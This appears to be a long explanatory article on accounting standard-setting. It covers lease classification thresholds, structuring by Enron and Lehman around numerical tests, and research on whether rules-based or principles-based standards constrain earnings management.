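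The boards succeeded with revenue, issuing nearly identical standards in 2014 that replaced much of the industry guidance in US GAAP with one general method. A company identifies what it has promised a customer, divides the price among those promises, and records revenue as it fulfils each one. Suppose a telephone company sells a handset and a year's service together for $1,000. Sold separately, the handset would cost $500 and the service $750, so the company assigns 40% of the price to the handset and 60% to the service. It records $400 when it delivers the handset and $50 in each month of service. The FASB was clearly willing to accept a general principle on a subject that affects almost every company.

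The boards agreed in 2016 that companies should show most leases on the balance sheet, but the FASB kept two ways of recording a tenant's costs and the IASB chose one. They disagreed more sharply about credit losses, the amounts that banks expect borrowers not to repay. After the financial crisis, both boards wanted banks to record these losses earlier. But by July 2012 they had worked on the wider financial instruments project for three years without an acceptable solution, which Hoogervorst called "deeply embarrassing".

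The US and international boards eventually issued different standards for loan losses. Suppose a bank makes a group of five-year loans and expects to lose $1 million on them, including $200,000 from defaults in the first year. Under US GAAP, the bank records the whole $1 million when it makes the loans. Under IFRS, it first records $200,000, then records the full expected loss on a loan only if the borrower's credit risk rises significantly. The boards disagreed about when a bank should report expected losses. Both methods rely on forecasts and judgment, so neither is simply a rules-based version of the other.

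### The SEC's warning in 2025

In Paris on 10 September 2025, SEC Chair Paul Atkins said the SEC might need "to engage in a retrospective review" of the 2007 decision to end reconciliation if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", Thomson Reuters reported. Atkins argued that stable funding had been one of the SEC's reasons for trusting IFRS.

The IFRS Foundation now funds a second board, which writes sustainability reporting standards. In passages quoted in Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*, Atkins told the foundation to put the accounting board first and warned against using accounting standards as a "backdoor" for political or social goals. His stated reason concerned the standard-setter's funding and priorities, as much of the 2012 debate had, rather than the precision of IFRS. Funding set out in law does not guarantee independence either.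 Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* notes that Congress had threatened the FASB's budget because of new income tax disclosure rules.

Later that month, a group calling itself the Shadow SEC objected to the speed of the SEC's plans. It argued in *Shadow SEC Statement No. 7* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that displacing international accounting standards would be a dramatic change, and that the SEC had recently lost many of the experienced staff who would have to study it. In August 2026, the IFRS Foundation named Sam Woods as the IASB's next chair (Cohn, 2026, *New chairs named for IASB, IFRS Foundation*). A week later, it announced plans to strengthen both of its boards.

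The exemption was still in force in June 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime*. The SEC could restrict it without reversing the 2007 decision by narrowing the definition of a "foreign private issuer", the only kind of company that may file IFRS accounts without reconciliation. It has been considering a narrower definition since June 2025. One option would also require these companies to be listed on a major foreign exchange. A company based in China and listed only in New York could then lose that status and have to prepare its accounts under US GAAP.

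## How do companies structure transactions around a numerical test?

A company that needs a machine can borrow money to buy it or lease it for a yearly rent. Borrowing puts a debt on the company's balance sheet. A long lease commits the company to much the same payments, but for over forty years US accounting standards let companies keep many leases off the balance sheet. Two percentages helped to decide which leases could be left off, and companies learned to write leases that fell just short of them. Companies also structured transactions around other numerical tests, most notoriously at Enron.

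### The four lease tests

The FASB issued its lease standard, SFAS 13, in 1976. It began with a principle: a company should account for a lease as a purchase with borrowed money if the lease gives it substantially all the benefits and risks of ownership. The staff of the SEC set out the tests that went with this principle in a 2005 report to Congress. A lease counted as a purchase if it met any one of them:

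- The company owns the asset by the end of the lease.
- The company has an option to buy the asset for well below its expected market value.
- The lease lasts for at least 75% of the asset's estimated useful life.
- The minimum payments have a present value of at least 90% of the asset's fair value, which is roughly its market price.

A lease that met one of the tests was a "capital lease", and the company recorded both an asset and a debt. Any other lease was an "operating lease", for which the company recorded only the rent as an expense each year and listed its future rents in the notes to the accounts.

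Suppose a machine costs $1,000,000 and will last ten years. A company leases it for seven years, pays rent at the end of each year, and returns it afterwards. Seven years is 70% of the machine's life, so the lease fails the 75% test, and classification depends on the 90% test. Present value is what future payments are worth today. At an interest rate of 8%, a payment of $172,000 due in a year is worth about $159,000 now, and later payments are worth less. Adding up all seven gives these results:

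| | Rent of $172,000 | Rent of $173,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of the payments | $895,496 | $900,702 |
| Share of the machine's fair value | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Type of lease | Operating | Capital |
| Debt on the balance sheet | None | $900,702 |

An extra $1,000 a year adds about $900,000 of debt. If the company already has $2 million of debt and $2 million of shareholders' equity, its debt-to-equity ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.45, which could breach the terms of a bank loan.

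The company has other ways to stay under 90%. Only minimum payments count, so the owner could charge a fixed rent of $160,000 plus a fee for each hour of use. The present value of the fixed rent is 83% of the machine's price, even if both sides expect the fees to bring the total to $173,000. The result also depends on the interest rate, which is partly an estimate. At 8.5% instead of 8%, the present value of the $173,000 lease falls to 88.6% of the price, and the company records no debt. An auditor can check the arithmetic exactly, but choosing the rate still requires judgment.

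The old international standard, IAS 17, used almost the same principle without the American percentages. Its test was whether a lease transferred "substantially all the risks and rewards" of ownership (Christensen, 2023, *An Evaluation of the Informativeness of the Dual-Classification System for Leases*). Under this test, an accountant would find it hard to justify treating the $172,000 lease as a rental and the $173,000 lease as a purchase. But two accountants could disagree about how to treat both leases, and a company could look for the one who preferred "rental". Researchers have compared reporting under precise and imprecise standards to see which gives managers more discretion.

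Both standards also forced every lease into one of two classes, although leases transfer the risks of ownership to varying degrees. In 1996 the G4+1, a group made up of the IASB's predecessor and standard-setters from several English-speaking countries, called this distinction "arbitrary and unsatisfactory". On this view, any dividing line, precise or vague, would leave large obligations off the balance sheet, so choosing a threshold other than 90% would not solve the problem.

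### How leasing changed after 1976

Before SFAS 13, most companies reported their capital leases only in the notes. The standard moved them to the balance sheet. Investors who read the notes learned little new, but the reported ratios changed a great deal. Imhoff and Thomas (1988), in *Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards*, expected balance-sheet debt to double at the companies in their sample that had relied most on these leases. Many loan contracts limited a borrower's debt, and many bonus plans depended on reported returns, so managers had reasons to undo the effect.

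The FASB at first gave companies until 1981 to bring their existing leases onto the balance sheet, after they complained that doing so would put them in breach of their contracts. The SEC shortened this to about two years, but allowed a company more time if it needed to settle such a breach.

Imhoff and Thomas compared companies' financing before and after the change, using a large database and a closer study of 158 companies. The most common response was to switch from capital leases to operating leases. Companies also leased less overall, issued more equity and reduced their ordinary debt. The companies that had disclosed the most capital leases in their footnotes before the change made the largest adjustments. This is good evidence that the standard caused the shift, because the effects of a general change in the leasing market would be less likely to match what each company had previously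 disclosed.

A numerical test can change real business decisions, for better or worse. Some companies probably signed shorter leases that left more risk with the owner, and the study doesn't show that every new operating lease was a disguised purchase. Similarly, a company that issues shares to repay debt has changed its finances as well as its accounts.

In 2005 the SEC staff described lease structuring as "an industry unto itself", with lawyers, banks, accountants and insurers selling advice. The staff reported that lease terms clustered just short of the numerical thresholds. About two years earlier, Robert Herz, the FASB's chairman, had told CFO magazine that the rules let companies ensure that no leases reached the balance sheet.

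The staff also estimated how much was missing from balance sheets. They read the filings of 200 companies, the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random, and found $206 billion of future payments under operating leases that the companies could not cancel. They extrapolated this to roughly $1.25 trillion for about 10,100 companies. Payments under capital leases, which did appear on balance sheets, came to only $45 billion.

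The $1.25 trillion is the undiscounted total of future payments. The staff noted that, at an 8% interest rate, equal payments over five years would have a present value of about 80% of their total, and equal payments over ten years about 67%. The debt missing from balance sheets was therefore perhaps $800 billion to $1 trillion. The $1.25 trillion also includes ordinary office and shop rentals that nobody had designed around the 90% test, so it does not measure the amount of structuring. The evidence for clustering came largely from the staff's experience of reviewing accounts.

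The staff also thought people would have had a much higher opinion of SFAS 13 if companies had kept signing the kinds of lease that existed when the FASB wrote it. Its thresholds may have separated purchases from rentals reasonably well in 1976, but they stopped doing so because companies changed their leases in response. A standard-setter who tests any proposed numerical threshold against existing contracts will therefore tend to overestimate how well it will work.

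### Creative compliance at Enron and Lehman

The socio-legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan call this creative compliance, which means using the wording of a law to escape its purpose without breaking it. It differs from fraud, in which people break the rules and hide it. A company that sets its rent at $172,000 to stay below 90% is complying creatively, but it commits fraud if it signs at $173,000 and reports $172,000. The same company may do both, as Enron did.

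Much of Enron's hidden debt sat in special purpose entities, which are companies or trusts that a sponsor sets up for a narrow task, such as holding certain assets and borrowing against them. A sponsor that controls an entity has to consolidate it, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own accounts. Accountants at the time generally judged control by votes. By convention, a sponsor could avoid consolidation if an independent investor held the votes and had invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets.

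Suppose a sponsor sets up an entity with $100 million of assets. An outside investor contributes $3 million and receives the votes, and a bank lends the other $97 million, which the sponsor guarantees. The entity's founding documents fix what it will do, so the investor has nothing important to vote on. The sponsor bears nearly all the risk of loss, yet the $97 million debt does not appear in its accounts.

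Enron also used such entities to hide losses. It owned shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections, that had risen about thirtyfold, but an agreement barred it from selling them. Enron had recorded the gain as income and would have had to record any fall as a loss. It therefore bought a "put option", a right to sell the shares at a fixed price, from an entity that would have to pay mostly with Enron's own stock. If both share prices fell far enough together, the entity would be unable to pay. Enron could treat the investment as insured in its accounts, although it was largely providing the insurance itself.

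On 19 November 2001, Enron filed accounts showing about $13 billion of debt but told its bankers that it owed about $38 billion. Neal Batson, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, traced about $14 billion of the difference to deals involving special purpose entities.

Some of Enron's accounting was wrong. In deals it called "prepays", a bank passed cash to Enron through an intermediary as payment for future deliveries of a commodity, and Enron promised to buy the commodity from the bank later for a larger sum. The price risks cancelled out, leaving a loan with interest, but Enron reported the cash as if it came from operating its business. The SEC staff concluded that Enron had improperly treated each part separately and should have accounted for the whole series of contracts as a loan.

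In 2003 the FASB replaced the voting test for these entities with an interpretation known as FIN 46, which it revised that December. Whoever bore more than half of an entity's risks and rewards now had to consolidate it. This test was closer to the purpose of consolidation than the 3% investment test, but it was still numerical. A sponsor that bore 70% of an entity's expected gains and losses could sell part of its interest until it held 45% and two other investors held 30% and 25%. No one would then have to consolidate the entity, because no one would hold a majority.

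Companies began to rearrange their entities before FIN 46 took effect. Seven of the 100 largest companies in the SEC staff's sample mentioned doing so in their filings, and the staff had learned informally of others. Under 4% of the whole sample reported or expected a material effect from FIN 46. The staff could not tell whether companies were consolidating many more special purpose entities than before, and noted that new structures designed to get around the test had already appeared.

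This evidence is ambiguous. If a sponsor really sells more than half its risk, it no longer has the exposure that the FASB wanted investors to see, so the rule has worked. The staff thought some of the changes were real transfers of risk and others were less substantial. They wanted more time before judging FIN 46, but warned that companies might structure transactions around it as they had with the lease standard.

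Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, used the amount of collateral in a deal to change how it reported its borrowing. Banks often raise cash for a few days through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they sell securities and promise to buy them back at a slightly higher price. A repo works like a secured loan, and banks normally report it as one. In the deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth 105% of the cash it received, a larger margin than usual, and on that basis reported the deals as sales. It used the cash to pay off other debts before the end of the quarter, then borrowed again to buy the securities back.

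A simplified example is a bank with assets of $1,000 million, debts of $960 million and equity of $40 million, so its assets are 25 times its equity. If it raises $100 million through an ordinary repo and uses the cash to repay other debt, its total assets and debts do not change, and the ratio stays at 25. If it reports the same deal as a sale, it removes $105 million of securities from its accounts and adds a $5 million right to buy them back. Assets fall to $900 million, debts to $860 million, and the ratio to 22.5 on the day investors see it.

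Creative compliance doesn't always protect the people who practise it, because American law also requires that accounts not mislead investors, and courts can apply this principle to accounts that follow every rule. The leading case is *United States v. Simon* (1969), in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of three auditors. Schulzke (2015), in *Wink, Wink, Nudge Judge*, recounts that eight expert witnesses had found the accounts consistent with GAAP, apart from one fairly minor error. The trial judge told the jury that the critical test was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position. Compliance with GAAP was persuasive evidence of good faith, but not conclusive.

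The SEC took a similar position in its case against Edison Schools, which ran public schools for a fee (Golden, 2002, *When Is Planning to Accelerate Earnings "Fraud"?*). Edison counted as revenue the teachers' salaries that school districts paid directly, and did not explain that it never received this money. The SEC objected to the missing explanation and said that technical compliance with GAAP would not protect a company whose filings mischaracterised its business.

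Many accountants treated following the rules as their whole duty. At the 2006 trial of Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, an accounting expert for the defence testified that "GAAP doesn't talk about misleading." After Lehman's collapse, its auditor, Ernst & Young, paid $99 million to settle investors' claims that it had misled them, and other defendants, including banks and Lehman's directors, paid more than $500 million. These payments came years after the investors lost their money. A principle that courts apply afterwards can deter some structuring, but an investor reading the accounts at the time still sees only the reported figures.

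### Putting nearly all leases on the balance sheet

The SEC staff recommended in 2005 that the FASB rethink lease accounting, preferably together with the IASB. The two boards agreed in 2016 on new standards, IFRS 16 and, in the US, ASC 842. Both took effect for most listed companies in 2019. A company that leases an asset now records the right to use it as an asset and the payments it owes as a debt, whether or not the lease resembles a purchase.

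For the machine, the company now records a debt of $895,496 if the rent is $172,000 and $900,702 if it is $173,000. The extra $1,000 a year adds about $5,200 to its reported debt, whereas it used to add $900,000. The change is smaller because the boards made the reported debt depend on the size of the commitment, rather than replacing the old dividing line with a better percentage or a vaguer phrase.

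Australian companies use international standards, so they provide a clear before-and-after comparison. For CPA Australia's *Request for Information* (2025), University of Melbourne researchers followed listed companies that existed throughout the period. The share reporting any lease debt rose from 42% in 2019 to 92% in 2020, and leases' average share of total debt rose from 18% to 51%. In a broader 2024 sample that included newer companies, 84% reported lease debt.

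Those Australian companies had been using the wording of IAS 17, which had no 90% test, and more than half of them still showed no lease debt in 2019. So replacing the American percentages with the international principle would probably have left a large share of leases off US balance sheets too. The figures can't show how many companies had arranged their leases to keep them off the balance sheet and how many had simply rented offices.

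More than 80% of companies in an international study kept the same overall level of leasing once the debt became visible, according to the *Literature Review* (2025) by staff of the Australian Accounting Standards Board. If hiding debt had been the main attraction, leasing should have fallen further. But leases also offer flexibility and tax advantages, and a company can't quickly replace all its rented shops with ones it owns.

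### The thresholds that remain

IFRS 16 exempts leases of 12 months or less and leases of low-value items such as small office equipment. Companies use both exemptions widely. The 12-month limit is a bright line, and a company can try to stay within it by signing for one year at a time.

A shorter lease reduces the recorded debt even without the exemption. If the company in the example signs for three years instead of seven, at $172,000 a year, it records about $443,000, roughly half as much. Years covered by a renewal option count only if the company is "reasonably certain" to use them. CPA Australia reports that companies differ significantly in how they judge this, especially for shops and infrastructure. The smaller debt is partly accurate, though, because a company with no renewal option has committed to less and may lose the machine or face a higher rent after three years.

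*Do Reporting Incentives and Consequences Change under the New Lease Accounting Standard?*, by Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin, finds that American companies still have an incentive to use operating leases to hold down reported debt, but that it is weaker under the new US standard. Companies whose borrowing costs are sensitive to their debt levels now appear to respond by shortening the period of their minimum lease payments.

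Companies can also avoid lease accounting by writing a contract so that it does not meet the definition of a lease. A contract contains a lease only if the customer has the use of a particular asset. Ric De Santi, a former deputy auditor-general of Tasmania, told CPA Australia's magazine INTHEBLACK that organisations can keep a contract off the balance sheet by giving the owner the right to substitute another asset. Local councils that hire rubbish trucks already differ over whether they are leasing the trucks or buying a service.

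The FASB kept two classes of lease, and a lease's class still affects reported profit. For an operating lease, an American company reports the same expense each year, $173,000 in the example. If the same lease counts as a finance lease, the new name for a capital lease, the company reports depreciation of the asset and interest on the debt. Together these fall from about $201,000 in the first year to about $141,000 in the last, but the total over the lease is the same. A manager whose bonus depends on profit before interest and depreciation would prefer the finance lease, because that measure excludes both costs. Christensen and colleagues find that companies with such targets use fewer operating leases.

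Keeping the two classes may still be worthwhile in the United States, where bankruptcy and tax law also distinguish between them. Christensen compared share trading in Australia, Canada and the UK, which dropped the classes, with trading in the United States. The gap between buying and selling prices, which tends to widen when outsiders know less than insiders, grew where the classes had matched a distinction in bankruptcy or tax law, but did not grow measurably elsewhere. The IASB writes standards for many legal systems and the FASB writes for one, so both may have chosen sensibly.

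Complaints about IFRS 16 now concern cost more than evasion. Some of the people CPA Australia consulted thought the standard accounted for about 20% of their audit fees, and said that some banks ignore the lease figures. Auditors seem to cope well, since only 4% of Australian audit reports in the 2024 sample listed leases among the most significant matters in the audit. Choosing an interest rate remains difficult because companies rarely know the rate built into a lease, so they have to estimate what they would pay to borrow.

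On 24 March 2026, all 13 members of the IASB voted to research ways to simplify the standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lease Accounting Set for Global Board's Simplification (Correct)* (2026). The board plans to consider simpler interest rates and less frequent recalculation of lease debts. It can accept some loss of precision now that no threshold depends on the result. Using 8.5% instead of 8% for the $172,000 lease changes the reported debt by about $15,000, or less than 2%.

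## Do precise accounting standards enable or constrain earnings management?

Earnings management means using accounting choices or specially arranged transactions to make reported results look the way managers want. The history of lease accounting shows that a numerical threshold encourages companies to arrange transactions around it, but not whether a vaguer standard would reduce manipulation or only change its form. Researchers have surveyed auditors, run experiments with finance chiefs and compared the accounts of companies under different standards. They have found fairly consistent evidence that precision affects how managers manage earnings, but mixed evidence on whether it makes them do so more or less.

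### Attempts that auditors remember

*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) reports a survey of 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 occasions on which they believed a client had tried to manage earnings, including what the client did, which accounting guidance applied and whether they made the client change its figures.

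The researchers classed a standard as precise if it used a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or banned the treatment. They classed an attempt to manage earnings as structured if the client had changed the timing or nature of a contract, transaction or activity, rather than an estimate. A company that shortens a lease to get under the 75% test has structured a transaction under a precise standard. A company that plays down its chance of losing a lawsuit has made a biased judgment under an imprecise standard, because US GAAP required it to record a loss if the loss was "probable" and could be reasonably estimated.

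Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, gives the counts:

| Standard | Client's method | Attempts | Auditor required a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Structured transaction | 46 | 7 (15%) |
| Precise | Judgment or estimate | 156 | 97 (62%) |
| Imprecise | Structured transaction | 21 | 7 (33%) |
| Imprecise | Judgment or estimate | 292 | 115 (39%) |

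Clients structured transactions in 23% of their attempts to manage earnings under precise standards, compared with 7% under imprecise ones. Structuring a transaction costs money, and the researchers thought managers would seldom pay for it unless the standard was precise enough to guarantee the auditor's approval.

Precision also affected which attempts auditors accepted. If a client had structured its transaction to meet a precise test, most auditors would not argue that the accounts misrepresented the substance of the deal, even if the standard warned that its criteria did not fit every case. If the client had not done so, the auditor could often cite a specific rule against the treatment, sometimes one the client seemed not to know. Under imprecise standards, auditors often said they could not prove the client wrong. Auditors accepted 21% of all 515 attempts because the client had shown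 that it complied with GAAP, 17% because they lacked convincing evidence against the client's position, and 18% for other reasons, usually because the amount was too small to matter.

Across both methods, auditors required changes in 51% of attempts under precise standards and 39% of those under imprecise ones. On these figures, precise standards constrained earnings management more than they enabled it. That advantage would disappear if structured transactions rose from 23% to about half of all attempts under precise standards, assuming auditors kept requiring changes to each kind of attempt at the same rate.

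The survey cannot show which standards lead to more earnings management in total, because auditors could describe only the attempts they had noticed. A bias inside a plausible estimate is easy to miss, and so is a lease shortened from eight years to seven because of the 75% test. The figures also count attempts rather than dollars, and they leave out managers who considered an attempt and gave up. The two groups of standards also covered different subjects. Numerical tests are easier to write for leases, which have contracts and fixed payments, than for lawsuits, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the subject rather than the wording.

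Managers most often tried to increase the current year's profit, and auditors were more likely to block these attempts than attempts to reduce it. Managers who wanted to reduce profit, for example to save some for a worse year, relied more on estimates and imprecise standards. Auditors sometimes accepted these attempts as cautious accounting. Auditors were also more likely to require changes from small clients than from large ones.

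### Auditors and finance chiefs react differently to vague wording

Most of the early experiments tested auditors, who tended to give their clients more freedom when the requirements were unclear. In a 1994 experiment that Nelson describes, audit partners were more likely to accept a treatment that raised a client's profit when the standard was less precise. In another, from 1997, auditors followed earlier cases when those cases all favoured one answer, but tended to let the client choose when the cases were mixed. A survey of 93 audit partners supports these results, as they reported that clear standards strengthened their position in negotiations with clients.

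A precise standard gives less protection if the evidence is open to interpretation. In a 1995 experiment, professional tax preparers had to meet either a strict or a lenient standard before they could take a position that favoured their client. Those under the strict standard interpreted the evidence more generously, and their final decisions were as aggressive as those of the preparers under the lenient standard.

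Nelson warned against concluding that vague standards always produce more aggressive reporting, because these experiments mostly gave people reasons to favour the client. When experiments gave auditors a reason to be careful, such as a client who might expose them to a lawsuit, the auditors interpreted the same vague wording more conservatively.

Chief financial officers, who prepare the accounts, responded in the opposite way from most of these auditors. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which CFOs decided how to report under either a more or a less precise standard. Those applying the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively and agreed more with one another.

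Two groups of professionals classified a lease. In one group, 49 people applied the American 75% test. In the other, 47 applied the international test of whether the lease lasted for "the major part" of the asset's life. Of those who applied the international test, 85% chose to put the lease on the balance sheet, a much larger share than among those who applied the American test.

The researchers attributed the difference partly to worry that regulators would second-guess the decision and partly to concern for the economic substance of the lease. A finance chief whose lease lasts for 74% of the asset's life can answer critics by citing the 75% test, but if the threshold is only "the major part" of that life, the finance chief has to defend the opinion that 74% falls short, possibly in court. *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), a review of this research by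 the consulting firm Brattle, also suggests fear of litigation as a reason for the caution.

Vague wording can make finance chiefs less willing to choose an aggressive treatment, because they expect to have to justify it, and auditors less willing to challenge one, because they expect to have to prove it wrong. Published accounts depend on both decisions, so an experiment on only finance chiefs or only auditors can't fully predict what the accounts will show.

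Other experiments with preparers have produced broadly similar results to those of Agoglia and colleagues. In a 2004 study by Jim Psaros and Ken Trotman, participants decided whether one company had to consolidate another in its accounts. Slightly more of them avoided consolidation under a rules-based standard than under a principles-based one. In a 2018 working paper, Marietta Peytcheva used a task that didn't involve accounting. She asked people to classify a picture as a duck or a rabbit and paid them in a way that favoured "rabbit". When the picture was more ambiguous, people given principles for classifying it were less likely to answer "rabbit" than people given rules, but there was no difference when the picture was fairly clear.

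### Which kind of supervision helps?

Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its financial reporting. A strong committee made finance chiefs less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one.

*Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type* (Jamal and Tan, 2010) reports an experiment in which experienced financial managers had an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet. They were told whether their auditor cared most about principles, rules or pleasing the client. The type of auditor made no difference to how managers reported the lease under a rules-based standard, but under a principles-based standard they were least likely to keep it off the balance sheet when the auditor cared most about principles.

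These findings are compatible if auditors and directors have different powers. An auditor has little basis for rejecting a lease that passes a numerical test, but can decide how strictly to read "the major part" in a vaguer standard. Directors can tell a finance chief not to exploit a numerical test even when the company passes it. Finance chiefs were already cautious under the vaguer standard, so a strong committee may have had little to improve. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

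Changing only the wording of standards may not improve reporting. Jamal and Tan expected principles to improve it only if auditors also became more principles-oriented. However, there is some evidence that the wording itself changes how auditors work. Peytcheva, Wright and Majoor (2014), in *The Impact of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards on Auditors' Motivations*, found that auditors under principles-based standards felt more accountable for the process they used to reach a decision. They also became more eager to understand the problem accurately and asked for more audit evidence.

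### When executives have to hold their shares

The chief financial officers in the experiment by Agoglia and colleagues had only short-term reasons to manage earnings. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2021), Hunter, Rose and colleagues repeated the lease task but varied how soon the company's executives could sell their shares. The 135 participants came from the United States and Bangladesh and had an average of 18 years' work experience. More than half were chief financial officers.

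Each participant played the controller, the manager in charge of the accounts, at a company that was just short of analysts' profit forecast. Treating a new lease as an operating lease would let the company reach the forecast. The lease ran for seven years with an option to renew for an eighth, and the eighth year counted toward the lease term only if the renewal price was a bargain. For an asset that lasts ten years, for instance, including the eighth year would raise the lease term from 70% of the asset's life to 80%. Even participants with the 75% test therefore had to judge whether the price was a bargain before they could apply the test.

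Half of the participants learned that executives could sell their shares at any time, and the others that executives had to hold them for at least five years. Everyone then rated the lease from 1 (definitely operating) to 10 (definitely capital), so a higher score means less aggressive reporting. The table gives average scores, followed by the share of participants who scored 6 or more, which can be worked out from the paper's regression:

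| Standard | Executives can sell at any time | Executives must hold for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Precise ("75 percent or more") | 5.60 (46%) | 6.39 (58%) |
| Imprecise ("the major part") | 6.93 (66%) | 5.09 (38%) |

Participants with short-term incentives were less aggressive under the imprecise standard, as in the earlier experiment, but those with long-term incentives were less aggressive under the precise one. Averaged over both kinds of incentive, the results under the two standards were almost identical, at 5.99 for the precise standard and 6.05 for the imprecise one.

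The reversal is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.026), but the evidence for each half is weaker. The statistically clear change was under the imprecise standard, where the average fell from 6.93 to 5.09 as the executives' horizon lengthened. The researchers did not separately test precise against imprecise wording for each kind of incentive. Their published averages and spreads imply a gap of about 1.3 points in both cases, with a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points for short-term incentives and 1.8 for long-term ones, so neither gap is clearly different from zero by itself. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that incentives change the effect of precision than it is that precise standards are better for companies with long-term pay.

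Hunter and colleagues expected this result because long-term debt on the balance sheet would displease executives who have to hold their shares for years. They also argued that preparers worry less about regulators when they are not trying to raise this year's profit. The participants' answers only partly support this explanation. Under the imprecise standard, those with short-term incentives gave more weight to the economic substance of the lease, which partly explains their caution. Fear that regulators would second-guess them did not explain the results in any group, although it had in the earlier experiment.

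The two standards also differed in strictness. Participants who applied the imprecise standard took "the major part" to mean, on average, at least 63% of an asset's life, so many of them were applying a stricter test than 75%. Adjusting for these interpretations did not change the main result. Among participants who put the figure between 70% and 80%, the pattern was similar but weaker (p just under 0.11).

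The participants could also raise profit by cutting the research budget, and they cut it by about $1 million on average, regardless of which standard and incentive they were given. An accounting standard for leases can't prevent a manager from reaching a profit target this way. Such cuts can harm a business more than an optimistic lease classification does, because the company gives up research.

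### Evidence from published accounts

Collins, Pasewark and Riley (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, tested whether the laboratory result holds in real accounts. They matched companies that used US GAAP with companies that used IFRS, all from the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue. They examined the companies' leases from 2007 to 2009, when the US numerical tests were still in force.

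Companies using US GAAP were more likely than those using IFRS to classify leases as operating. In 2009 the average company capitalised 9% of its leases under US GAAP and 14% under IFRS, and the medians were 3% and 10%. Ten of the 32 companies using US GAAP capitalised none, compared with four of the 32 using IFRS. The two groups leased a similar share of their assets, so the difference can't be explained by American companies leasing more.

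The comparison is between companies in different countries, whose laws, lenders and regulators differ as well as their accounting standards. The international standard had an additional test for assets so specialised that only the lessee could use them, though this probably affected few leases. A low share of capital leases does not prove manipulation, since some companies have good business reasons for short leases.

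*The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) is less encouraging about principles. It examined two changes that a standard-setter can make: adding an explicit requirement to use judgment in applying a principle, and removing bright-line tests. Neither materially increased the use of capital leases among retail and transport companies, which lease heavily, in Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States. The main study period included the years when Australia and the UK switched to international standards, and one test added Canada's later switch.

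Following countries through a change of standards reduces the influence of permanent differences between them, so it better tests what would happen if a country replaced its rules. But old habits can hide the effect of new wording. Accountants who had learned to think in percentages could still interpret "the major part" as 75%, and companies could keep signing the same leases.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Even under the international standard, the companies that Collins and colleagues studied kept an average of about 86% of their leases off the balance sheet. Removing the thresholds may have made some difference, but a small one compared with the amount of leasing that stayed off the balance sheet.

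Folsom, Hribar and colleagues (2017), in *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes*, measured how much principles-based standards affected each American company's accounts each year. They rated US standards on derivatives among the most rules-based and those on inventory among the most principles-based, so a company's score depended on which standards mattered to its business. On average, companies more affected by principles-based standards reported earnings that were more informative, more persistent from year to year and more closely related to future cash flows.

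Folsom and colleagues also found signs that managers at the same companies used their discretion to manage earnings when the company was near bankruptcy, issuing shares or growing fast, and when its profit was close to a prominent benchmark. Average earnings quality can still improve if most managers use vague standards to describe their business honestly, even though some use them to mislead. But investors and lenders probably have the most to lose in the situations where these signs appeared.

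Audit outcomes show a similar split between average companies and those under pressure to manage earnings. *Principles-based accounting standards and audit outcomes* (Cho and Krishnan, 2023) found that American companies more affected by principles-based standards had lower audit risk, paid lower audit fees and received their audit reports sooner. Their auditors also issued fewer warnings that the company might not survive the next year. Companies with strong incentives to manage earnings did not see these benefits.

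The lower fees are surprising if vague standards make auditors ask for more evidence, as Peytcheva and colleagues found. Differences between businesses may explain the lower fees. An experiment can change the standard while keeping the audit task the same, but real companies often differ in both. For example, a company with large derivative positions has a more complicated business as well as more detailed standards to follow. The same problem affects the results on earnings quality, because a company with simple operations may report steadier profits for reasons unrelated to accounting.

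### Why the results conflict

Studies of aggressive reporting have often measured different behaviour. In the lease experiments, participants received a finished contract and could not renegotiate it, so the experiments measured biased judgment but not structuring. Clients in the survey by Nelson and colleagues used structuring over three times as often under precise standards. Studies of published accounts include the effects of both methods but rarely show why a company chose a particular contract. The survey covers both methods and the auditors' view of the motive, but only for attempts that an auditor noticed.

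Incentives and enforcement also vary from study to study, and both affect how people use rules and principles. Nelson concluded that practitioners tend to report in line with their incentives however precise the standard is. They can structure the transaction or stretch the evidence under a precise standard, and stretch the standard itself under an imprecise one. He therefore recommended vigorous enforcement of standards vague enough to offer no safe harbour. Without enforcement, a finance chief has less reason to fear being second-guessed, but enforcing a principle can cost more than enforcing a rule, as in Schantl and Wagenhofer's model. The University of Iowa article *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation* describes class actions by American investors, which also suggest that precise rules protect companies in court.

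*How do auditors' use of industry norms differentially impact management evaluations* (Boyle, 2024), an experiment with 191 managers, notes that less precise standards give auditors an incentive to fall back on what other companies in the industry do. If most airlines keep a certain kind of lease off the balance sheet, an auditor who follows the norm will accept the same treatment from the next airline. A company that knows the norm can plan around it, even though the standard itself is vague.

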